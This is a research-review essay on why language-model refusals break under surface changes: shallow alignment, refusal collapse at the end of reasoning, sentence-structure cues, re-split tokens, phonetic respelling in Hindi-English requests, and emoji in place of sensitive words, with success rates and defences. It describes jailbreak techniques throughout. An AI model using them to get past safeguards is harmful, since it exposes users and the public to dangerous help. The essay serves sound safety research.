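Training a chat model on an unrelated task can weaken its refusals. For example, training Llama to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for moving the model's token probabilities away from their original values, and made it much stronger for the first five tokens of a reply than for later ones. The rate then rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

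The same protection had a larger effect when the training examples were harmful, reducing Llama's rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. It made little difference for Gemma on the summarizing task, because that training had barely weakened Gemma's refusals. Training Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful opening made such openings much less effective, which also supports the explanation from the opposite direction.

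These experiments are strong evidence that, in two chat models from 2023 and 2024, the start of a reply had an outsized influence on the rest, and that changing or protecting the start was often enough to change the model's safety.

### Models that reason before replying

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the first token they produce belongs to the reasoning. The reasoning may run to hundreds of words, and the model can use it to detect a harmful request before writing the first word of the reply. It could also restate a misspelled or run-on request in standard English and assess that version. If models did this reliably, unusual spelling would matter much less.

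*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, described earlier, found that training on written-out reasoning produced a different internal mechanism of refusal, but a different mechanism can still have a weak point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) measured several reasoning models' tendency to refuse at each point in their reasoning. The models were partially aligned, meaning that they refused some harmful requests and answered others. Their refusal scores were about as high as those of well-aligned chat models during most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the very end.

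The drop occurred at a fixed set of tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. These tokens are the same for every request, so they carry no information about harm themselves. The model has to retrieve that information from its earlier reasoning through attention, the mechanism that lets each position draw on the positions before it. If the retrieval fails, the model begins its reply without a strong tendency to refuse, even though it recognized the harm a moment earlier. Models also sometimes recognized harm without refusing in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied.

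*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the models' activations at the start of the reasoning already strongly indicated whether they would refuse or comply, and that later reasoning often had little influence on the outcome. The paper compares this with research on easier reasoning problems, where the final answer can often be read from the activations at the first few tokens. Some of the reasoning may therefore justify a decision the model has already made.

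The two findings seem to conflict, since one puts the critical moment at the end of the reasoning and the other at the beginning. Both could be right if the early activations contain information about whether refusal will collapse later. A probe could then predict the collapse from those activations even if they don't cause it.

If the model does decide early whether to refuse, restating an unusual request in plain English may come too late to help. Researchers could test this by measuring how inclined the model is to refuse just before and just after it restates the request. Some developers of new defences still treat the opening as decisive. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, for example, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write an explicit decision before it replies.

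### What moves the first words

Shallow safety alignment explains why a small change can turn a refusal into an answer. For example, a typo that moves the logit gap by 1 in either direction can do this to a request with a gap of 0.5, but not to one with a gap of 5. If typos raise the gap about as often as they lower it, that would also explain why David and colleagues saw nearly as many answers turn into refusals as refusals turn into answers.

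It does not explain why some kinds of text mostly make refusals less likely. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, refused far fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. With a drop that large, the change of language must reduce refusals on average, and nothing about the first words of a reply implies that it should. The cause has to lie in how the model processes the request. For low-resource languages, one candidate is the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues measured. For run-on sentences and other unusual phrasing, the model may have learned to rely on the form of the sentence.

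### Sentence structure as a misleading cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues at Northeastern University, MIT and Meta investigated this possibility in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with that sequence are about geography, a model may learn to treat the sequence as a sign of geography. One model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

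For a controlled test, they trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 factual statements from Wikipedia. The statements covered 17 kinds of relation, such as the country a place is in or the director of a film. Each subject area had its own sentence structure, and the wording was neutral, so that only the structure revealed the subject. The researchers then changed the sentences in several ways and also put facts from one area into another area's sentence structure. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

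| Sentence | Structure from the same area | Structure from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the first column, replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, even though it changed the sentence's meaning. Moving the fact into another area's sentence structure cut accuracy by almost half. The model had therefore learned to use sentence structure as a cue. If it had only memorized which names go together, changing the structure would not have lowered accuracy. Both the larger and the smaller model had this problem.

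The row for random words shows that the model usually failed in this experiment when the words made no sense, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. Structure strongly influenced the model's answers but did not fully replace meaning. The training data also limits the finding, because structure indicated the subject far more reliably there than it does in ordinary text.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, including GPT-4o. They could not see which structures had appeared in each model's training data, so they inferred this from its answers. If a model answered correctly with a given wording, they counted the wording as belonging to the right area, and if it failed, to another. They then tested close variants. This test is flawed because a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will do worse on variants of sentences it has already failed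 on. GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 on a sentiment task is therefore weak evidence about syntax. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because the companies do not disclose the training data.

### Does refusal depend on sentence structure?

Refusal training could contain the same kind of misleading cue. In one public set of safety examples, Shaib and colleagues found that the structure of "Can you guide me on how to" occurred 87 times. If harmful requests often take that form, a model may learn to refuse partly because of it. The model would then miss harmful requests in other forms and refuse harmless ones in that form.

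The study's first example illustrates the second error better than the first. OLMo 2 refused to explain how to "bomb an interview", which means to do badly in one. When the researchers rephrased the question with a structure from a different part of the training data, the model answered. They treat this as a safety failure because the training data called for a refusal, but most people would probably consider the answer harmless.

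A larger test used 1,000 harmful requests, of which OLMo 2 7B normally refused 40%. The researchers added a sentence modelled on other training tasks, either step-by-step reasoning or mathematics, and varied its wording as before. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused when the added sentence came first.

| Version of the added sentence | Reasoning task | Mathematics task |
|---|---|---|
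| Exact training wording | 2.5 | 48.1 |
| Synonyms | 35.7 | 25.1 |
| Antonyms | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 21.5 | 44.9 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 34.9 | 54.5 |

Sentence structure cannot account for most of the fall in the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. The version with synonyms has the same structure and nearly the same meaning, yet the model still refused 35.7% of the requests, about the same as for the paraphrase, whose structure is different. The exact words seem to have mattered most, perhaps because the model had seen them many times in training next to examples that never called for a refusal.

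The mathematics sentences often had the opposite effect. With the exact wording, refusals rose from 39.9% to 48.1% when the sentence came before the request and to 65.2% when it came after. The paper's summary row marks both increases as decreases. Every version raised the refusal rate when it came after the request, in one case to 78.5%. Text from tasks without refusals therefore does not always make a model less likely to refuse.

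The added sentences were also instructions, so a model might have carried out the added task and treated the harmful request as material for it, without giving dangerous help. The large test counted refusals and did not grade the other replies for harm, although the researchers separately give examples of harmful ones. They did not test reasoning models.

The synthetic experiment is good evidence that models can learn to rely on sentence structure, while the refusal test shows mainly that familiar wording can raise or lower the refusal rate. Reliance on structure might explain why run-on requests get past refusal training, but this remains a plausible guess. Removing full stops and joining clauses changes a sentence's structure, and if the safety data consist mostly of short, tidy questions, a run-on request may lack some of the cues the model learned to associate with refusal.

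Shaib and colleagues recommend using more varied sentence structures within each subject area of the training data. For refusal training, that would mean writing both harmful and harmless requests in the same many forms, including long and badly punctuated ones, so that a request's form no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

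## Respelled words and re-split tokens

A language model receives a misspelled word as different tokens from the correctly spelled word. The tokenization explanation is that this change in tokens weakens refusal. If so, refusal should also weaken when the tokens change but the spelling doesn't. Geh and colleagues tested this by splitting the text of the same requests into different tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, respelled sensitive words by sound in requests that mixed Hindi and English, then examined a model's internals to find where refusal failed. They conclude that tokenization is the root cause, although some of their measurements point to a later stage of processing.

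### One word, several splits

The table shows four ways to split the word *revolution*, an example from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Split | Number of tokens | Distance from the canonical split |
|---|---|---|
| revolution | 1 | 0 |
| re + vol + ution | 3 | 3 |
| re + v + ol + ution | 4 | 4 |
| r + e + v + o + l + u + t + i + o + n | 10 | 10 |

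The last column gives Geh and colleagues' measure of distance, which is the number of token insertions needed to turn the canonical split into the new one. Deletions are not counted. All four rows contain the same letters, so if a model treats them differently, the split must be the reason.

Geh and colleagues tested how much meaning survives re-splitting by giving 15 multiple-choice questions to three open models with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters. They drew 128 random splits at each distance from the canonical split. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew.

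*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model kept when the prompt was split into tokens in an unusual way.

| Model | Random split | Split into single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

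Most of these benchmarks are in English, where models cope best. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the tests in 27 languages. Random splits lowered scores by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input cannot be the main cause.

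### Refusal when only the split changes

Geh and colleagues measured refusal at different distances from the canonical split, using a single harmful request for malicious software. They drew 16 random splits at each distance, generated 32 replies to each split, and scored how fully each reply answered the request. Scores tended to be lowest for the canonical split and to rise with distance. In Llama 3 they fell again at larger distances, probably because the request's meaning was being lost. In OLMo 2, which may retain the meaning better, they seemed to keep rising.

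This is the clearest evidence for the tokenization explanation, because no letter of the request changed. But the curve is based on one request, so it cannot show how large the effect is for harmful requests in general. Geh and colleagues also found that splits chosen to weaken refusal raised the scores of all three models on three sets of requests. The effect is therefore not limited to one request, though these results are weak evidence of what an average split does.

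People who use a hosted chat service normally cannot choose how their text is split, because the company's tokenizer splits it in the standard way. Someone who runs an open model can feed it any tokens, and so can someone using a hosted model that accepts raw tokens. A company can prevent this on its hosted models by accepting only text, or by converting the tokens back to text and splitting it again. The conversion loses some information, because different tokens sometimes spell the same string. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 8,381 such pairs and Llama 3's has 309,862.

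Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers also change the split when they trim or replace a tokenizer after pretraining, for example to cover more languages. Ghosh and Jyothi did not measure refusals, but if refusal depends on the split, such a change could weaken it even for people who type ordinary text. Developers should therefore test refusals again after changing a tokenizer.

Some developers re-split text as a defence. Maskey and colleagues describe a version that skips 20% of the tokenizer's joins at random. Random splitting can disrupt attack text tuned to particular tokens, but Geh and colleagues' curve suggests that it might also make a model slightly more likely to answer a plain harmful request.

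### Why understanding might carry over better than refusal

Geh and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training. They argue that pretraining is so extensive that a text's meaning becomes attached to many of its possible splits, even though the model is trained on only one. Refusal training may be too small to do the same. They suggest that a full solution might require safety examples in pretraining.

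Zheng and colleagues' results complicate that account. Base models, which have had only pretraining, wrote garbled text when the prompt had an unusual split. After supervised instruction training, the same families of models replied fluently, although the instruction data contained only canonical splits. Fluency from a relatively small training stage therefore carried over to splits the model had never seen, so the size of the stage alone does not explain why refusal should not carry over too. One possible reason is that every example in the stage teaches fluency while only a few teach refusal, but neither study tested this.

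In the experiments, models also mistook unusual splits for spelling mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 92% of words that had an unusual split, so it could tell what they were. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, it was right only 55.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues think that base models imitate these apparent mistakes, whereas instruction training teaches a model to reply in clean text even when the question is messy.

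The model seems to distinguish poorly between re-split and misspelled text, which makes the results on re-split text more relevant to ordinary users. Someone typing a message cannot choose an unusual split but can easily misspell a word. Because the model may treat the two alike, it is also harder to tell why a re-split request gets past refusal training. The cause may be that its tokens are unfamiliar, or that the model processes it as badly spelled text, which safety data rarely contain.

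### Spelling by sound

In text messages, people often spell words as they sound, especially in a language that is not their first. Aswal and Jaiswal give the example of *dezain* for *design*. They expected models to understand such spellings because pretraining data include a lot of informal writing, but to refuse less reliably because safety data mostly use standard spelling.

The researchers took 460 harmful requests in 23 categories from three public collections and prepared three versions of each. The first put the request in English as a hypothetical scenario. The second mixed Hindi and English, all in Latin letters. The third also respelled the sensitive words by sound, which altered about 11% of the text. The researchers tested each version at six randomness settings and averaged the results, so these figures are not inflated by counting the best of many tries, as the figures for random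 typos were.

The table shows the percentage of replies that a grading model counted as harmful answers. The figures in brackets show how many of the non-refusals were relevant to the original request.

| Model | English | Hindi and English | Mixed and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (100) | 25 (99) | 50 (99) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 (99) | 34 (98) | 63 (95) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24 (98) | 65 (89) | 55 (65) |
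| Mistral-7B | 68 (99) | 74 (94) | 68 (74) |

In GPT-4o-mini and Llama, mixing the languages raised the rate of harmful answers, and respelling raised it again by about as much or more. Nearly all the answers stayed on topic, so the grader was not simply mistaking nonsense for help. The increases are too large to be chance. In Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers is 30.5% to 38.2% for the mixed requests and 59.0% to 66.4% for the respelled ones.

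Respelling did not have this effect in the other two models. Gemma gave fewer harmful answers to the respelled requests than to the mixed ones, and the relevance of its replies fell from 89% to 65%, which suggests that it often misunderstood the new spellings. Mistral already answered most of the requests when they were written in plain English, so there were few refusals for respelling to prevent.

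*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether models would produce derogatory words in Bangla. Writing the prompts in Latin letters lowered the models' comprehension from 89.1% to 83.8%, yet they produced the words in 95.5% of cases. Stray spaces lowered comprehension further, to 76.2%, and the models produced the words in only 68.7% of cases. Many of the replies were confused or nonsensical, so the lower rate was not necessarily a sign of better safety.

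The text models Aswal and Jaiswal tested date from 2024 or earlier, but their study also included newer image generators. Respelling raised the rate of harmful images from Google's Nano Banana Pro but did not consistently raise it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where a separate filter blocked many requests.

External filters also performed poorly on the respelled text. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the harmful English requests and 7.4% of the respelled ones. A filter that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, would either block both harmful and harmless respelled requests or let both through. The measured perplexity was about 420 for harmful respelled requests and 440 for harmless ones, compared with 23 and 26 in English.

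Respelling did not remove all of the models' refusals. The researchers also put the requests inside four jailbreak templates, which are standard texts that tell a model to ignore its rules. GPT-4o-mini answered 50% of the respelled requests without a template but at most 18% with one. Llama's rate fell from 63% to at most 21%. These models had probably learned to refuse such templates, even when the request inside was badly spelled. The coverage of the safety data explains this result more easily than the tokenizer does, since the respelled words broke into the same fragments with or without a template.

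### Which words contribute to a refusal

To find out why respelling worked, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token of a request contributed to a refusal in Llama-3-8B. They used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral input x′, moves in small steps to the real input x, and records at each step how strongly a small change at token i would affect the output. The contribution of token i is

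Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt,

where F measures how strongly the model favours the refusal and t runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one.

In an English request about promoting hate speech, the words *hate* and *speech* contributed strongly to the refusal from the input up to layer 16 of the model's 32. They also did so in the mixed version, which kept them in English. In the respelled version, the sensitive words broke into short fragments that contributed little. The researchers concluded that these fragments suppress the words that would normally trigger a refusal.

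The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The researchers chose examples in which respelling had worked and the replies were still relevant, so the analysis cannot show how common the pattern is. In their main example, the respelled version also replaced the English word *discrimination* with a Hindi one and translated several neutral words, so spelling was not the only difference.

Their plots may also exaggerate the contrast, because they omit every token with a contribution between −0.20 and 0.20. Suppose a word contributes 0.36 to the refusal as one token, and that respelling splits it into three fragments that contribute 0.12 each. The total is the same, but the plot would show the whole word and hide the fragments. Adding up the contributions of each word's fragments would show whether the word's influence had fallen.

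### Where the signal is lost

Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3-8B to distinguish harmful English requests from harmless ones, using activations averaged over the whole request. They then applied the same probes, without further training, to requests in the mixed and respelled form.

The probes were about 99% accurate on English requests at every layer. On respelled requests, their accuracy was about 50% at the input, no better than guessing. It rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, then fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

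The tokenization explanation predicts the low accuracy at the input, since the fragments look nothing like the English words the probe was trained on. By layer 7, however, the model had combined the fragments into a representation that the probe could classify as harmful. The tokenizer had therefore made the words harder to recognize without destroying the information needed to recognize them. Later layers had access to that information, but the model still often answered.

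The later fall to 50% accuracy is harder to interpret, because the activations may still have separated harmful requests from harmless ones. If respelling shifted all the scores to one side of the probe's threshold, the probe would give every request the same label and score 50% on equal numbers of each, even if every harmful request scored higher than every harmless one. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift in low-resource languages. An AUC for each layer, or a probe trained on respelled requests, would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved.

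The last layers of a model also prepare its next token. If Llama was about to reply in a mix of Hindi and English, its activations in those layers could differ from those before an English reply for reasons unrelated to safety. As in Aziz and colleagues' study, the probes may also have picked up a difference in topic.

### Training the later layers to match

To find out whether the model uses the information that the probes detected, Aswal and Jaiswal retrained part of it. They froze everything up to layer 17 and trained layers 18 to 32 on pairs of requests that had the same meaning, one in English and one respelled. The training minimized

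L = αL₁ + βL₂,

with α and β both set to 1. The first term, L₁, compares activations. For each trained layer, it takes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for the English and respelled requests, then averages the results over the layers. It is zero when the two point in the same direction at every layer.

The second term, L₂, compares outputs. It is τ² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare chat and base models. Here it measures how much the retrained model's next-token probabilities after the respelled request differ from the original model's after the English request. The temperature τ, set to 2, makes both sets of probabilities more even so that less likely tokens also influence the training.

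Nobody had to label which requests to refuse. The training taught the new model to respond to a respelled request with probabilities similar to those the original model gave for the English version, so the new model learned to refuse if the original had refused and to answer if it had answered.

The researchers tested the result on 521 respelled requests they had generated automatically from another collection, and the share of harmful answers fell from 46% to 22%. They also trained versions with only one of the two terms.

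| Training | Harmful answers | Relevance of replies that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Matching activations only | 40% | 42% |
| Matching outputs only | 19% | 86% |
| Matching both | 22% | 91% |

Matching the activations restored the probes' accuracy in the later layers but hardly reduced the harmful answers, and it made the other replies much less relevant. Matching the outputs reduced the harmful answers most, and the probes' accuracy recovered as a side effect. Aswal and Jaiswal think the second result confirms that the difference in the later layers causes the failure. The first result counts against a simple version of that claim, because most of the failures remained after the difference that the probes measured had largely disappeared. These probes therefore did not measure well what the model needs in order to refuse.

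The researchers' explanation is that training can make the activations similar along directions that refusal does not depend on. The averaging may also have mattered, because a model begins its reply from the activations at the end of the prompt, and two requests can have similar averages but differ at that point.

The retrained model received the same fragments as before, and its first 17 layers processed them in the same way, yet the rate of harmful answers fell by more than half. For many of the respelled requests, the signal that reached layer 18 was therefore good enough to support a refusal. The experiment does not show whether the model became too cautious. The study does not report how often the retrained model refused harmless respelled requests, and the relevance score leaves out refusals, so a model that had learned to refuse most badly spelled text would still do well on both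 measures in the table.

### Is tokenization the root cause?

Respelling a word changes both its letters and its tokens, so Aswal and Jaiswal's success rates cannot show which change matters. They also did not test English requests respelled without added Hindi. The rise from 34% to 63% in Llama could come from the token fragments, from spellings that are missing from the safety data, or in part from added Hindi words like those in their main example.

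Their findings inside the model suggest that the split makes words hard to recognize at the input, but that refusal fails later. The middle layers recover the meaning of the fragments, and the later layers do not turn that meaning into a refusal. After suitable training of those later layers, the same tokens can lead to a refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal describe a gap between pretraining, which includes informal spelling, and safety training, which does not. This is mismatched generalization, and the tokenizer is one reason the model processes the two kinds of text differently.

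*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* makes a stronger claim for the tokenizer's role. It reports that fragmenting safety-critical words removed the usual first token of many refusals in five model families, and that three public alignment datasets contained no deliberately fragmented text. However, the researchers chose those changes by optimization, and the lack of fragmented examples is also a gap in the training data's coverage.

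Geh and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that how a word is split into tokens has an effect of its own. A next step would be to compare three versions of the same requests, using a correctly spelled word in its usual token, the same word in fragments, and a misspelling that breaks into the same number of fragments. If the fragmented word weakened refusal as much as the misspelling, fragmentation would be enough to explain the effect. If only the misspelling weakened refusal, the unfamiliar spelling would be the more likely cause. Each version would also need to be tested on harmless requests, with a check that the model had understood the text.

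### Models that read bytes

Another way to test the explanation is to remove the tokenizer. Computers store text as bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. A byte-level model's vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, so each stored text can be split in only one way. A misspelling then changes a few bytes instead of replacing a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones.

In *Byte Language Models* (2026), models that read text as bytes spelled at least 99.8% of ordinary words correctly, while comparable models with a tokenizer spelled between 51.7% and 81.8% correctly. The models with a tokenizer spelled random strings almost perfectly, presumably because those strings already reach them in small pieces. They had trouble with common words, whose letters are hidden inside a single token.

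Byte-level models also handle messy text better. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compared a tokenizer-based model with one that combines bytes into words. When the researchers scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, the byte-based model lost less accuracy. When they put the whole prompt in capitals, the tokenizer-based model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-based one. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model did worse than tokenizer-based ones on ordinary coding problems, but better when the researchers counted only each model's worst result across five altered versions of each problem.

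These comparisons measured performance on ordinary tasks, not refusal. Better understanding of misspelled text could make a model safer or less safe. A byte-level model might recognize a misspelled harmful word more easily. But if its refusal training covered only standard spelling, it might just answer misspelled harmful requests more competently.

The leading models still used tokenizers when *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) described a way to build byte-level models with less training. The method converted the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted model scored 75.1 on tests of character understanding, compared with 56.0 for the original, although extra training on spelling tasks accounts for some of the gain. It scored almost the same as the original on multiple-choice science questions (65.5 versus 66.3)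 and somewhat lower on mathematics (48.9 versus 55.3).

A converted model and its original would make a useful pair for testing refusal, because they share most of their training. If both received the same refusal training and answered respelled requests equally often, the tokenizer could hardly be the main cause. Bolmo would be an imperfect test, though, because a misspelling could still disturb how it groups and represents a word. It groups bytes into patches to save computation, and it first learned where to put the boundaries by copying the original tokenizer. It also keeps the original's stored representations of whole tokens and adds them to those of the bytes. A model that processes every byte separately would be a cleaner test but would need much more computation.

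### Training on varied splits

Developers can also keep the tokenizer and vary the splits during training, so that the model sees the same text in many forms. Steger and colleagues did this with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters and questions about the letters in words. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 94% on canonical splits and about 64% on random ones. After training on varied splits, several versions lost less than one percentage point on random splits compared with canonical ones. Accuracy on splits chosen to cause mistakes was 69.6% with the best method and 6.1% with ordinary training. The varied training did not slow the finished model down, and accuracy on canonical splits stayed about the same.

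Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with a broader task. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 splits of each, and tested it in many languages. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones. But the model still depended on the split as much as before, with random splits reducing its accuracy by 8.6%, compared with 8.5% before training. When they trained it on 30 copies of the canonical split instead, the reduction was 9.4%, so varying the splits helped a little. Steger and colleagues may have seen a larger gain because they used about nine times as many training questions, or because their questions were about spelling, where the split matters most.

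Neither study tested refusal. Applying the method to safety data would be simple, since it needs no new prompts or translations, only different splits of the existing prompts. The direct benefit would be limited to open models and services that accept raw tokens. It would be wider if a model that had learned to refuse re-split requests also refused misspelled ones. This is plausible because Zheng and colleagues found that models confuse the two, and a small open model would be enough to test it.

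## Emoji in place of words

Unlike a misspelling, an emoji shares no letters with the word it replaces, and its meaning depends on the text around it. The winged-banknotes emoji can mean "well-paid" in a question about jobs and illegal profit in a question about fraud. Emoji are much more common than ciphers in everyday messages. Their effect on refusals is difficult to measure because anyone who puts emoji into a request usually rewrites the rest of the sentence to fit them.

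### Turning the emoji back into words

*When 😊 Turns Hostile* (Cui, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study, separated the two changes. The researchers had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests from a public collection, replacing sensitive words with emoji and adding other emoji as decoration. People then corrected any rewrites whose meaning had changed. The researchers tested seven models from 2023 to early 2025. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the study reported the percentage of replies that scored 5, a stricter measure than most attack success rates.

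They then tested each rewrite again with words in place of its emoji, and once more with the emoji simply deleted.

| Model | Original request | Rewrite with emoji | Rewrite with words restored | Rewrite with emoji deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 65.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 | 64.0 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
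| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 28.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 40.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 32.5 |

On every model, the rewrite got more extremely harmful replies with emoji than with words, so the emoji had an effect of their own. But the version in words also did much better than the original request on most models, although it contained no emoji at all. The share of the total increase that appears without emoji is

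(W − O) / (E − O),

where O is the rate for the original request, W the rate with words restored and E the rate with emoji. This share is 8% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for GPT-4o, but 66% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 76% for Qwen2.5-72B and 83% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On those last three models, rewording did most of the work. Anyone who compared only the original and the emoji version would credit emoji with an increase of 57.5 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, when they added 10.

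The wording may matter so much because it changes what is being requested. In the paper's main example, the original asks for step-by-step instructions for a crime, while the rewrite, even when put into words, asks for an outline of how someone else might commit it. The researchers also told the models to answer directly and briefly, because the models otherwise tended to explain the emoji at length. That instruction can also discourage refusals, so if the original requests came without it, it accounts for part of the apparent effect of rewording. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, which answered many more harmful requests when the requests were rewritten in a different style, still in ordinary words.

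For the last column, the emoji were deleted, leaving gaps where the most sensitive words had been. Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B still gave extremely harmful replies to about a third of these requests, slightly more than when the words were there. The models may have guessed the missing words from the rest of the sentence, or GPT-4o may have given top scores to replies that only sounded harmful. Cui and colleagues did not investigate which explanation is correct.

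### Replacing words and decorating them

In a smaller test with 50 of the requests, replacing sensitive words with emoji mattered more than adding emoji as decoration. When the researchers put the sensitive words back but kept the decoration, the rate of extremely harmful replies fell on every model, by 8 to 34 percentage points. Removing only the decoration lowered the rate by up to 14 points and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-72B.

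Cui and colleagues argue that decoration still helps, because GPT-4o's rate was 40% with decoration and restored words but only 14% with no emoji. However, those figures come from different sets of requests, and Qwen2.5-72B shows the reverse, with a rate of 10% with decoration and restored words and 30% with no emoji.

Maddula's study is better evidence about emoji used as decoration because it left the harmful words unchanged. It placed each request inside a short question with two emoji. The models misunderstood almost none of these requests. The average rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 22.9% to 20.3%, but the effect differed between models. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 12.0% to 0.3%, while Mistral 7B's rose from 91.0% to 98.7%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which Maddula reports separately, answered three of the plain requests and none of those with emoji.

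The added question could have caused some of these changes, so they don't measure the effect of emoji alone. The study also didn't test harmless requests, so Gemma may just have started declining messages that looked strange.

### Recognition, refusal and tokens

To find out why emoji worked, Cui and colleagues replaced only the sensitive words in 100 requests with emoji. They first asked four models whether the emoji expressed harmful intent. GPT-4o recognized it in 87% of the requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81%, Qwen2.5-7B in 65% and Llama-3-8B in 41%.

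The four models rank in the same order in the main experiment, where their rates of extremely harmful replies were 65.8%, 64.0%, 40.2% and 28.5%. The models that read the emoji best also gave extremely harmful replies most often. Mismatched generalization predicts this, but four models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a trend.

GPT-4o's 87% also suggests that it often detected the harm and answered anyway, as some open models did in Swahili. But the researchers had told it to look for harm, and ordinary requests don't include that instruction. They report no results for harmless requests with emoji, and a model that labeled every request with emoji as harmful would have scored 100%.

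The second test measured how emoji change the start of the reply. If y is the first token of the model's refusal, x is the original request and x′ is the version with emoji, the change is

log P(y | x′) − log P(y | x).

With natural logarithms, a value of −2 means that emoji made the refusal token about seven times less likely. The values were consistently negative for GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike the logit gap, this measure does not account for what replaces the refusal token, which could be a helpful opening, a question about the emoji or another kind of refusal. In one of the paper's examples, Llama began as if to comply but gave no detailed content.

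The result fits shallow safety alignment, but it was nearly guaranteed. The models had refused all 100 original requests but did not refuse some of the emoji versions, so the tokens that begin refusals must usually have become less likely. A more informative experiment would test whether a model trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues' study, also resists emoji better.

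Cui and colleagues also plotted the activations at the last token of each request, and the originals and emoji versions formed separate groups. They suggest that emoji push a request outside the region where the model learned to refuse. But the plot used the last layer, where requests that lead to "Sorry" would probably separate from those that lead to "Here's" whatever the cause. They also did not plot ordinary paraphrases, which might shift the activations just as far.

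In a test of several tokenizers on 1,393 emoji, those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 split over 97% of the emoji into more than one token. Most emoji take up four bytes, and a tokenizer with no single token for an emoji represents it with several tokens that each cover part of those bytes. These tokens have almost nothing in common with those of the word that the emoji replaces.

But the same is true of most synonyms and translations, so different tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The words-restored comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting an emoji into several tokens, because it changes the symbol as well as its tokens. Researchers could run a cleaner test with the few emoji that have their own token, by giving a model the same emoji once as a single token and once in fragments, as Geh and colleagues did with ordinary words.

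### Emoji in web text

Cui and colleagues propose that pretraining data is another cause. They searched about 100,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web text, for the 61 emoji that occurred more than 20 times in their rewrites. They found 398 samples with at least one of these emoji and had GPT-4o judge the context. About a third of the emoji appeared in disreputable text, such as advertisements for gambling, pornography, illegal downloads and dubious ways to make money. The researchers suggest that frequent exposure to emoji in such text may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests that contain them.

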